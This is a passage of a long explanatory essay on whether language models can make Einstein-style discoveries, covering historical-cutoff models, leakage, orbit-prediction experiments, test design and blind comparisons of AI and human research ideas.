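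Farmer gives the example of an AI model that can read images and was working from a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics at the centre of the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. The two fields use different vocabularies, but both draw short lines that look the same after half a turn. Farmer thinks these drawings reveal a shared symmetry that is hidden by the difference in vocabulary.

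He calls this a demonstration that such a thing is possible, not evidence of general ability. Someone had also chosen a helpful figure. But one real example is enough to refute a claim that it can never happen, and this one may be closer to Einstein's case than it looks. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, suggest that the equivalence principle was itself an identity abduction, because it recognised inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity. The principle meets most of Farmer's conditions. Acceleration in one direction corresponds to gravity in the other, and the principle implies that gravity bends light, which someone can check.

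Balani and Panda also report a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Einstein's route was not the only one. Richard Feynman later started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, and reached the same equations largely by deduction. Feynman already knew the answer, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907. His route still shows that the theory can be reached without imagining a fall, which counts against the view that the imagined fall was indispensable.

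Balani and Panda use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. He was trying to explain the radiation from hot objects, and bodily imagination had no obvious part in it. But Balani and Panda overstate the case when they say he had no data to compress, because he first found his radiation formula by fitting new measurements and only then looked for a theory behind it. The example is therefore much better evidence that inventing a theory doesn't require a body than that it requires more than induction.

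Balani and Panda think inventing a theory requires a penalty for being wrong, which language models lack. They argue that holding on to a failing theory took Planck more and more effort, whereas an LLM uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one. They cite an experiment in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar questions to 17% on unfamiliar ones while its uncertainty about the next word hardly changed. This is a reasonable warning about the model's confidence, but it is weak evidence about invention, because a person can also be confidently wrong without using extra energy, and a program can treat a contradiction as a reason to start again.

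Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematicians also need to jump, but would need a different, abstract kind of simulation. His argument about falling bodies therefore does not explain why an AI could not come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, which is half of what Hassabis asked for.

### Invention as search and testing

The main alternative to Zahavy's account is that abduction consists of producing many candidate explanations and testing them, so developers don't need to build a special faculty for it. The evidence often supports more than one hypothesis. According to *GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating abductive reasoning, producing a varied set of plausible hypotheses should count as success even if most later turn out to be false.

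Suppose an LLM has a probability p of producing the right idea on each attempt. The chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, about 700,000 attempts give an even chance, but if p is zero, the chance stays zero however many attempts the model makes.

For an LLM, p is not strictly zero, because the model gives every possible next piece of text some probability. But p is also above zero for a program that types random letters, so a nonzero p is little evidence of creativity. Zahavy must mean that p is too small for any realistic amount of computing to succeed, but neither he nor his opponents estimate it.

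The test's error rate matters just as much. If the test wrongly passes one bad idea in a thousand, those 700,000 attempts will yield about 700 false theories alongside the true one. A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, which helps explain why search works so well for proofs. Theories of nature are harder to test, though Einstein had some checks long before Eddington's expedition. A candidate had to satisfy the equivalence principle, agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak, and ideally account for Mercury's orbit. A program could have scored equations against these requirements. But Einstein had chosen several of them himself, including the equivalence principle, and choosing them was a large part of the discovery.

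Reinforcement learning could also raise p. Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make the successful kinds more likely. The model can then learn methods that were not in its training text. Zahavy has worked on a more ambitious version, in which a system invents variations of a hard problem and learns by solving them. He and his colleagues used it on a chess position devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, and AlphaProof used it to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zahavy replies that such variations keep the rules of chess or mathematics fixed, while Einstein had to change the rules. That is true of the training problems, but only experiments can show whether the habits a model learns from them carry over to open questions in physics.

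A more radical reply is that people don't jump either, and only recombine what they already know. Zahavy criticises the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that automates research, for recombining existing concepts. One could say much the same of Einstein, whose general theory of relativity combined a nineteenth-century geometry of curved spaces, a field theory modelled on electromagnetism and a long-established fact about falling bodies.

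This reply weakens the idea that human invention is different in kind, but invention is still hard. Ten thousand known concepts can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and almost all of them are worthless. Einstein's choice of geometry for a theory of gravity was extraordinary, even though geometry and theories of gravity already existed. If invention is recombination, most of the difficulty is in knowing which combinations are worth years of work, an ability Hassabis calls taste.

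### Testing one part of the jump

These arguments can suggest what a machine might be missing, but they can't measure what it can do. Even if Einstein needed to imagine falling, another kind of mind might not, and we can't infer how often an LLM will come up with a good theory from its lack of a body. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) try to make part of the question measurable. They divide the jump into four steps and test the second, in which a model must give up its default answer because the constraints rule it out.

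Their simplest puzzle has a starting point, a hidden middle stage and an end point. The middle stage may have at most three elements, and the constraints require an operation on it that moves something, puts everything back when applied twice, and leaves alone the element that the starting point leads to. The only solution is three elements, with one staying put and the other two swapping places. Without the operation, the obvious guess would be that the middle stage has one element.

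Three leading models (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the default answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the constraints, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. This is good evidence against a crude version of the structural argument, that LLMs can only reproduce the most familiar pattern.

The weaker models' results also show how hard it is to generalise about LLMs. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without writing out their reasoning first, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. When Shi and colleagues let four other models write up to 18,000 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 12,000, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. Many of the failures at the lower limit occurred because the models ran out of tokens, which could have been mistaken for a lack of ability.

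Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that an ordinary solver program could pass the test. Their test is like giving someone Einstein's list of requirements, so it does not weaken Zahavy's central claim. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gets closer to real discovery. It puts an AI agent in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The agent places test particles, watches how they move and tries to work out the law. It has to decide for itself which features matter, though people still set it the task of finding a law.

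Other researchers doubt that there is a single jump to measure. Shi and colleagues cite Silvère Gangloff, who wants separate tests for different mechanisms of creativity, and Diego Saldaña-Ulloa, who conjectures that the hardest part is withdrawing an axiom. Einstein's case fits Saldaña-Ulloa's conjecture, since he had to give up absolute time before he could build a new theory. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (July 2026), Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann still described LLMs' capacity for abduction as "poorly understood", which is hard to reconcile with Zahavy's confidence that they are incapable of it.

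Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* that even when a model produces a successful result, outsiders usually can't search its training data to verify that the finding is new. The model may have already read about the idea it appears to have invented.

### Current models and machines in general

Zahavy is writing about LLMs, and he expects machines with good world models to do better. The two kinds of system are already being combined. Hassabis told Fry that his company had connected Genie to SIMA, an agent that runs on Gemini, so that SIMA could explore a world while Genie generated it. He expects such projects to merge eventually into one large model. If that model invented a theory, both Zahavy and his critics could claim to have been right, because it would be both a world model and a language model.

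Another objection, from a commentary in The Ruffian on Zahavy's paper, is that enthusiasts respond to every gap in AI's abilities with "not yet", which nobody can prove wrong. The objection applies to Hassabis's long-term optimism, but less to his description of the systems of January 2026, which people can check against what those systems did.

His optimism rests on his guess that a Turing machine could model everything in the universe. In the podcast he called the limit of such machines the central question of his life, and said that nobody has found anything non-computable. He treats warmth, touch and the other senses as information that a computer could in principle process, so in his view the bodily experience Zahavy emphasises is not a permanent barrier.

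Hassabis takes seriously one objection, Penrose's view that quantum effects in the brain matter to the mind. He accepts that if Penrose is right, ordinary computers will never have what the brain has. Zahavy also draws on Penrose, quoting him to show that Einstein was doing more than noticing patterns, but does not share his view that human understanding is beyond computation.

Even if Hassabis is right, a Turing machine has unlimited time and memory, so a theory it could find in principle might take a real computer too long to find. He cites Go and protein folding as signs that ordinary computers can go further than complexity theory suggests. These examples are encouraging but don't contradict complexity theory, which is largely about the hardest cases, because AlphaGo and AlphaFold only had to find good answers to the cases they were given. Hassabis told Fry that he doesn't think anyone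 knows where the limit is.

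## Experiments in rediscovering known physics

Hassabis's Einstein test would replace some of this argument with an experiment in which a model trained only on earlier knowledge tries to make a known discovery. In February 2026 he proposed a training cutoff of 1911, with general relativity as the target. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* places the proposal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* places it in the Bangalore interview of 17 February, which it treats as part of the summit. According to Zaruko, Hassabis said, "It's clear today's systems couldn't do that." Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses his other version of the test, with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target.

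The cutoff year determines what the model has to invent. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends starlight passing the Sun. The training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore include the idea that Zahavy thinks an LLM could not have produced. The model would still have to work out that gravity is curvature and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years and Grossmann's help. With a cutoff at the end of 1906, the model would have special relativity to build on but would also have to come up with the equivalence principle.

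In the 1901 version, the model would start from a known conflict in physics. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism gave light a fixed speed, which did not fit Newton's rule for adding speeds. Michelson and Morley had also failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. To reach special relativity, the model would have to drop the assumption of absolute time. The Huxiu commentary predicts that an LLM would identify the conflict but try to resolve it within Newtonian physics, because its training data determine what it treats as reasonable. That may be right, but nearly every physicist in 1901 also tried to resolve it that way.

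### What a pass would mean

Rediscovering known physics would mainly give scientists a reason to trust a model's new theories. If an LLM proposed a theory of quantum gravity tomorrow, physicists might need decades to test it. They would have some reason to take it seriously in the meantime if the same kind of system had already worked out relativity from old books and journals.

Passing the test would be a reason to trust the method of building the model, since a model that knew nothing after 1911 would be of little use in modern physics. Developers would have to train another one on modern text in the same way and hope that the ability carried over. The test also relies on a discovery already known to have been possible. We know that special relativity was within reach in 1905, when Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the equations, but nobody knows whether the ingredients of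 the next great theory exist yet. A model could therefore pass the historical test and still make no progress on quantum gravity.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far. He trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text published before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He calls it GPT-1900 in its documentation. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity would not fit.

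Hla trained the model in stages, starting with 22 billion tokens of general text. For the version that *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes, Hla then filtered anachronisms out of a collection of physics texts and trained the model on it five times. The later stages were training on example answers and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.

Hla then gave the model observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons, but it doesn't make them faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, or quanta, each with the energy hν that Planck had introduced five years earlier. An electron that absorbs one packet leaves with at most

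K = hν − W

where W is the energy it needs to escape the metal.

One of the model's answers came near this idea. According to Zhang (2026), whose article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* summarises a report in *Nature*, the answer suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. The model did not develop the thought. Most of its other answers failed because they imitated the sound of old physics texts but showed no understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

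The pulses are less impressive than they first appear. Einstein's packets explained the experiment because he tied their energy to the frequency of the light. That link leads to the equation above, which Robert Millikan could then test in the laboratory. The model gave no such link. Before 1900, George Stokes had also already explained X-rays as a succession of pulses in the ether, and a model trained on the physics of the period could have applied his picture to ordinary light. That would still be a reasonable guess, and perhaps even a small example of combining ideas, but it is far from quantum theory.

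For general relativity, Hla gave the model the elevator thought experiment, but it still did not find the theory. The thought experiment was an enormous hint, because coming up with it was a large part of Einstein's own insight. The failure is therefore more informative than it would have been without the hint, though a success would have been much less impressive.

The other prompts helped too. Philipp Lenard published the finding about bright light and fast electrons in 1902, so a model with a 1900 cutoff has to get it from the prompt. That seems fair, since a physicist could have done the experiment earlier. The reinforcement learning gave the model more help. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model had to reason about why its nineteenth-century physics failed to explain an observation. It was therefore given both the observation that mattered and the fact that the old theory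 was at fault, which scientists at the time had to work out themselves. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he calls it an earlier milestone. The score is for reasoning about contradictions that people had already picked out, so it can't be read as a rate of discovery.

Some versions were probably also exposed to twentieth-century knowledge. According to Hla's physics model card, the standard base model, which he trained on 22 billion tokens, includes some data from after 1900. Hla made a cleaner base for the physics version, but the reinforcement-learning version seems to be built on the standard one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a rival historical model, notes that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern LLMs had written freely, which could also have introduced modern knowledge. This casts little doubt on the failures,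 because later knowledge could only have helped. But the answer about pulses needs to be checked against the training data of the exact version that gave it.

Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size, on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. Its training data cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. That makes it a better candidate for the special relativity test, because Einstein started from much the same physics.

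### The 1930 model and leakage

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with a later cutoff. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because earlier works had entered the public domain in the United States.

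The model can't be used for either version of Hassabis's test because physicists had published relativity and most of quantum mechanics by 1930. Levine and colleagues quote his question about general relativity and suggest later targets for their model, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. These were still proposals in April 2026.

Levine and colleagues came closest to a result in programming. They showed talkie a few short Python programs and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few, all with single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse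 functions. The success is small, but talkie can hardly have learned about computer programs from the newspapers of 1930.

Leakage happens when later knowledge slips into training data or prompts that are meant to exclude it. A library may have misdated a book, or an old book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some documents. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and could name laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang says the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, but the examples that Levine's team published stop in the years just after the war, so the later date rests on Zhang's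 summary of the *Nature* report.

A second experiment by the same team hints at how far the problem extends. The team measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*, in bits per byte of text, where fewer bits mean a better prediction. The predictions worsened for events after 1930, but they worsened most for events of the 1950s and 1960s. The world may have changed slowly at first, so that a reader from 1930 could follow the news of 1938. But leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s would produce the same delay, and the measurement alone can't separate the two explanations.

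Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training. Levine's team avoided ready-made modern examples and took their first questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern LLM, to judge talkie's replies, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team admits that this feedback made the model's habits more modern, and the 7-billion-parameter version began to answer in numbered lists. The danger would be greater in an Einstein test, because a judge trained on relativity could reward answers that lean towards it, even if the model being tested was never trained on a modern sentence.

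*A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, which takes its assistant answers from the wording of historical sources to avoid this. Its developers also compare leakage with knowledge by asking about events from before and after the cutoff. The comparison is useful because a model that knows nothing would otherwise look free of leaks. Even the largest historical models recalled only a modest share of the events before their cutoffs.

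Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work reliably, though it would be much easier. *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) notes that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when its connection to the question is only causal. A model trained on thousands of explanations of relativity has also learned which experiments turned out to matter, and this could guide its answers even if it avoided every modern term.

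### How weak the historical models are

These models had very little training data by modern standards. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, on 18 trillion tokens, about 70 times talkie's total and 800 times GPT-1900's. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, training talkie took about a fifteenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and training GPT-1900 took about a seven-hundredth.

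Poor text quality is another problem. Software has to turn scans of pages printed in 1930 into text, and older programs make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which makes the text unusable for these experiments.

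*Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark of how well models represent the past. On its knowledge questions, the two versions of talkie scored 20 and 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98 and Kimi K3 scored 94. The 1930 model scored higher than both on authenticity, with 32 to their 27 and 24. It seems to have learned how people of the period wrote much better than what they knew. Hla's model tended to fail in the same way.

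TypewriterLM's cutoff is only two years later than the one Hassabis proposed, but it is also too weak to be expected to discover general relativity, whatever text it was trained on. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it does about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The failures are real, but they are poor evidence about the best systems of early 2026, which Hassabis was describing. A model that struggles with school science would fail the Einstein test even if LLMs in general could invent theories. Levine's team offers a way to estimate the effect of size and data. They trained a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed roughly half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.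 Both could be given the physics problems, and if the twin could not explain relativity coherently after reading about it, the older model's failure to invent it would mean very little.

### A model that predicts orbits

A simulation avoids the shortage of old text, because a computer can generate as many planets as an experiment needs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used simulated orbits to ask whether a model that predicts well has also learned the law behind its predictions. The historical parallel is with Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who later explained them with a force:

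F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides.

The team, whose senior author was Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated 10 million solar systems with between one and ten planets each. They turned the positions into sequences totaling 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, since planets don't move far between observations. But its average squared error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating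 the last position.

The researchers tested what the network had learned with an "inductive bias probe", in which they gave it small new tasks and examined how it generalised. In Newton's physics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. The team created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the right answer was a simple function of those quantities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared its answers on other inputs with those of an "oracle", a simple model with direct access to the true quantities. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have treated physically similar situations alike. It often failed to do so, and it sometimes gave similar answers for very different situations.

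They then tested directly whether the network had learned the force law. They trained it on examples of the true force in thousands of simulated systems and had it predict the force in others. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predictions. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. When they used the oracle's predictions instead, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time.

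The study came out in July 2025, not July 2026 as Zhang writes, and each sample contained many planetary systems, so Zhang is also wrong to describe a separate law for each system. The second error affects the interpretation because all five samples, each made up of 1,000 randomly chosen points, came from the predictions of a single trained network. If a network has no simple law, a program that must return a short formula will return a different meaningless one for each sample. It therefore seems more likely that the network had a collection of rules of thumb than that it had five laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues suggest something similar.

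The masses add a subtler difficulty, because a light planet's orbit around a heavy sun doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, for the same reason that all bodies fall at the same rate. The force on the planet does depend on its mass, so the network had to predict a quantity that the orbit doesn't fully determine. The researchers reduced the problem by showing the network two true force values from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. The network still failed. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. In this formula the force does weaken with distance, but far too quickly at long range, and it doesn't depend on the second mass.

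The team also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLMs whose training data certainly covered Newton's law of gravitation. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, even though all three models could have stated the law. The test was small, with five solar systems, and the models are now well over a year old. It measured whether they could recognise a known law in unfamiliar data, but that should be easier than inventing new physics.

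In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, lead author Keyon Vafa says the question was whether models had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding. He leaves open whether they could, and a later study suggests he was right to do so.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how Vafa's team had set up the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and made every bin a separate token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu's team found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. With such a map, the network couldn't measure distances well, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

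Liu and colleagues made three changes. They fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and shortened the stretch of the past that the network could see. The first two changes were enough for the network to learn Kepler's ellipses. With a long history available, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued along the curve. The third change made that strategy much harder and pushed the network towards Newton's. Over a short time step Δt,

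r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The two latest positions are enough, provided the network can work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. With the shorter window, the researchers found representations of the Newtonian force inside the network.

This result is good evidence against reading the first study as proof that transformers can't learn physical laws, but weaker evidence that they can discover them. Every orbit in the new dataset had a central body of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. More importantly, the researchers already knew that the future depends only on the present state and chose the window to match. That was a deep idea about nature in the seventeenth century, and an AI scientist would have to work out for itself that it could ignore the longer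 record of the past.

### Designing a better test

A fair Einstein test would use more than one discovery. Historians could choose about ten, from several sciences, and keep the list secret until the model had finished training. The list should include problems that look alike but have different kinds of solution. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune. The same kind of explanation failed for Mercury, which needed a new theory of gravity. A model that proposes new physics in both cases, or a planet in both, has learned a general preference for radical or cautious answers. A good physicist would want to know how the two cases differed.

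The prompts should come in a fixed order, from very little help to a great deal. The first might ask only what is wrong with current physics, the next could name an anomaly, and a much later one could describe the elevator. The testers would then report how much help the model needed. The model should also be free to ask for the result of any experiment that scientists of the time could have done, because choosing the evidence for it gives away part of the answer. For the same reason, the prompt writers should finalize the prompts before seeing any of the model's replies.

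To rule out luck, the model should have to choose one answer and defend it. Suppose a judge mistakenly passes 2% of vague answers. If testers search 100 such answers for the best one, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one false success, compared with 2% for a single answer. The answer should also lead to a number that someone can check. For general relativity, this could be the 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's drift that Newton's theory leaves unexplained. According to Zhang, Mullainathan would also judge an AI's theories by their simplicity and by how much they explain, which would guard against a complicated formula that happens to give the right number.

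Developers should also publish the training text, so that outsiders can check whether it already contains the idea a model seems to have rediscovered. This is one advantage historical models have over commercial ones. Developers could estimate how much text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data by asking the model about later events. Training historical models at several sizes, each with a modern counterpart of the same size, would show whether a failure came from the cutoff or from a weak model.

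Other designs allow researchers to test the strongest models directly. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual technical terms. This makes recall harder, but a model trained on the original may still recognise it. ARIA's *can an ai scientist really discover knowledge* describes an AI called Albert that uses instruments to explore virtual worlds with completely different laws. As in DiscoverPhysics, the AI has no known answer to recall. But the designers have already decided what can be measured and that there is a law to find, so these worlds are better for testing whether an AI can find a theory than whether it would think to look for one.

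A historical test with a really strong model will be hard to run. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less text survives from before 1911, and even less from before 1901. Developers might make up part of the difference by training the model on calculus and geometry problems that a physicist in 1900 could have understood and a computer can check. That could make it much better at reasoning without teaching it any later physics.

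## Blind comparisons of AI and human research ideas

Researchers can test current models without waiting for better historical ones. They ask a model for new research ideas, mix them with scientists' ideas, and have experts rate them all without knowing who wrote which. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the model can't recall it.

### The 2024 study

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced LLMs. Forty-nine of them, mostly doctoral students, wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both). The writers had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. Each received $300, and the five best ideas earned another $1,000 each.

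The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, including mathematics, coding and social bias, the model read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. The team removed near-duplicates, and the model ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Every idea had to concern prompting, the wording of instructions to an LLM, because other researchers could later test such ideas with few resources.

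The team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic, put both in the same template, and had an LLM rewrite them all in one style. In a small check, experts could tell the two apart only half the time. For a third set of ideas, Chenglei Si picked AI ideas by hand instead of using the model's ranking.

Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10. For novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The AI ideas Si picked by hand averaged 5.81. For feasibility, the AI ideas averaged 6.34 and the human ideas 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

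The two sides did not compete on equal terms, though. The model's 49 ideas were the top-ranked ones out of some 28,000, while each person submitted one. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, points out that the study compares two particular ways of generating and selecting ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also didn't agree much. When they were split into two halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

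Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt included the earlier titles and an instruction not to repeat them. This weakens the case for invention as search, which relies on independent attempts. On average, the model needed about 20 attempts to produce each distinct idea, and it needed more as it went on because the share of new ideas kept falling.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

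Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not allow changes to the core method. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

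| Average score (1–10) | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every scale. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but not whether they were worse than the human ideas.

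Some of the fall was probably due to chance, because unusually high scores tend to drop when ideas are scored again. On effectiveness, the AI ideas in the follow-up had started about half a point above the average for all the AI ideas, and the human ideas about a quarter of a point below the average for all the human ideas. Even measured from the first study's averages, the AI ideas lost about 1.4 points and the human ideas about 0.3, so chance doesn't explain the whole gap.

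An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" owed much of its early appeal to an expensive evaluation that never happened. The proposal promised that native speakers and cultural experts would rate the model's answers, and one early reviewer thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced these raters with an LLM judge to save time and money. A later reviewer complained that, without human ratings, it was hard to know whether the answers had become better adapted to different cultures. Six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but the gap remained when the team excluded those six.

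A reviewer said another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not do much better than a basic prompt for empathy.

An idea can also seem new because the reviewer doesn't know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original researchers confirmed the cases. The experts did not search a matching set of human proposals, so the figure doesn't show that people borrow less. The result is still a reason to check high novelty scores from reviewers who had only half an hour.

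### Newer models and other sciences

Most of these studies concern computer science, but *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested plans for eight projects in physics and astronomy. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) each wrote a one-page plan. Four physicists rated the human plans at 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans at 3.51. That is a good result for 2025 models given a single attempt. But experts had supplied the title, background and goal of every project, so the models only had to work out how to answer a question they were given.

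Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, left more of the choice to the models. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. Eleven reviewers judged 96 of the proposals and 96 real papers from 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The papers scored 4 points higher on presentation and 20 points higher on expected success.

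The test was only partly blind, because reviewers correctly labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, though they also wrongly labelled 39% of the papers that way. The comparison also favours the papers, because people usually publish projects that have worked. The six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were mostly small or cheap, and well behind the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek's proposals still scored higher than the papers on contribution (64 to 54), but not on expected success.

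Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the proposals anticipated what researchers later published. An LLM judge compared the problem, motivation, approach and plan of each 2026 paper with those of the most similar proposals. The models reached only 18% of the level at which the human papers matched one another. They found the same problems as the papers far more often than the same solutions. In one paper, researchers retrained part of a network to reuse the components it had recently loaded, whereas an AI proposal left the network unchanged and added a system to predict which components it would need.

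Matching human ideas is a poor measure of creativity, since an original theory would match nothing. It isn't a reliable measure of quality either. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas and received the worst reviews. Zhong and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that reviewers expected proposals without a human counterpart to succeed least often. But those are predictions, and in the follow-up by Si's team, scores before a trial were only weakly related to scores after it.

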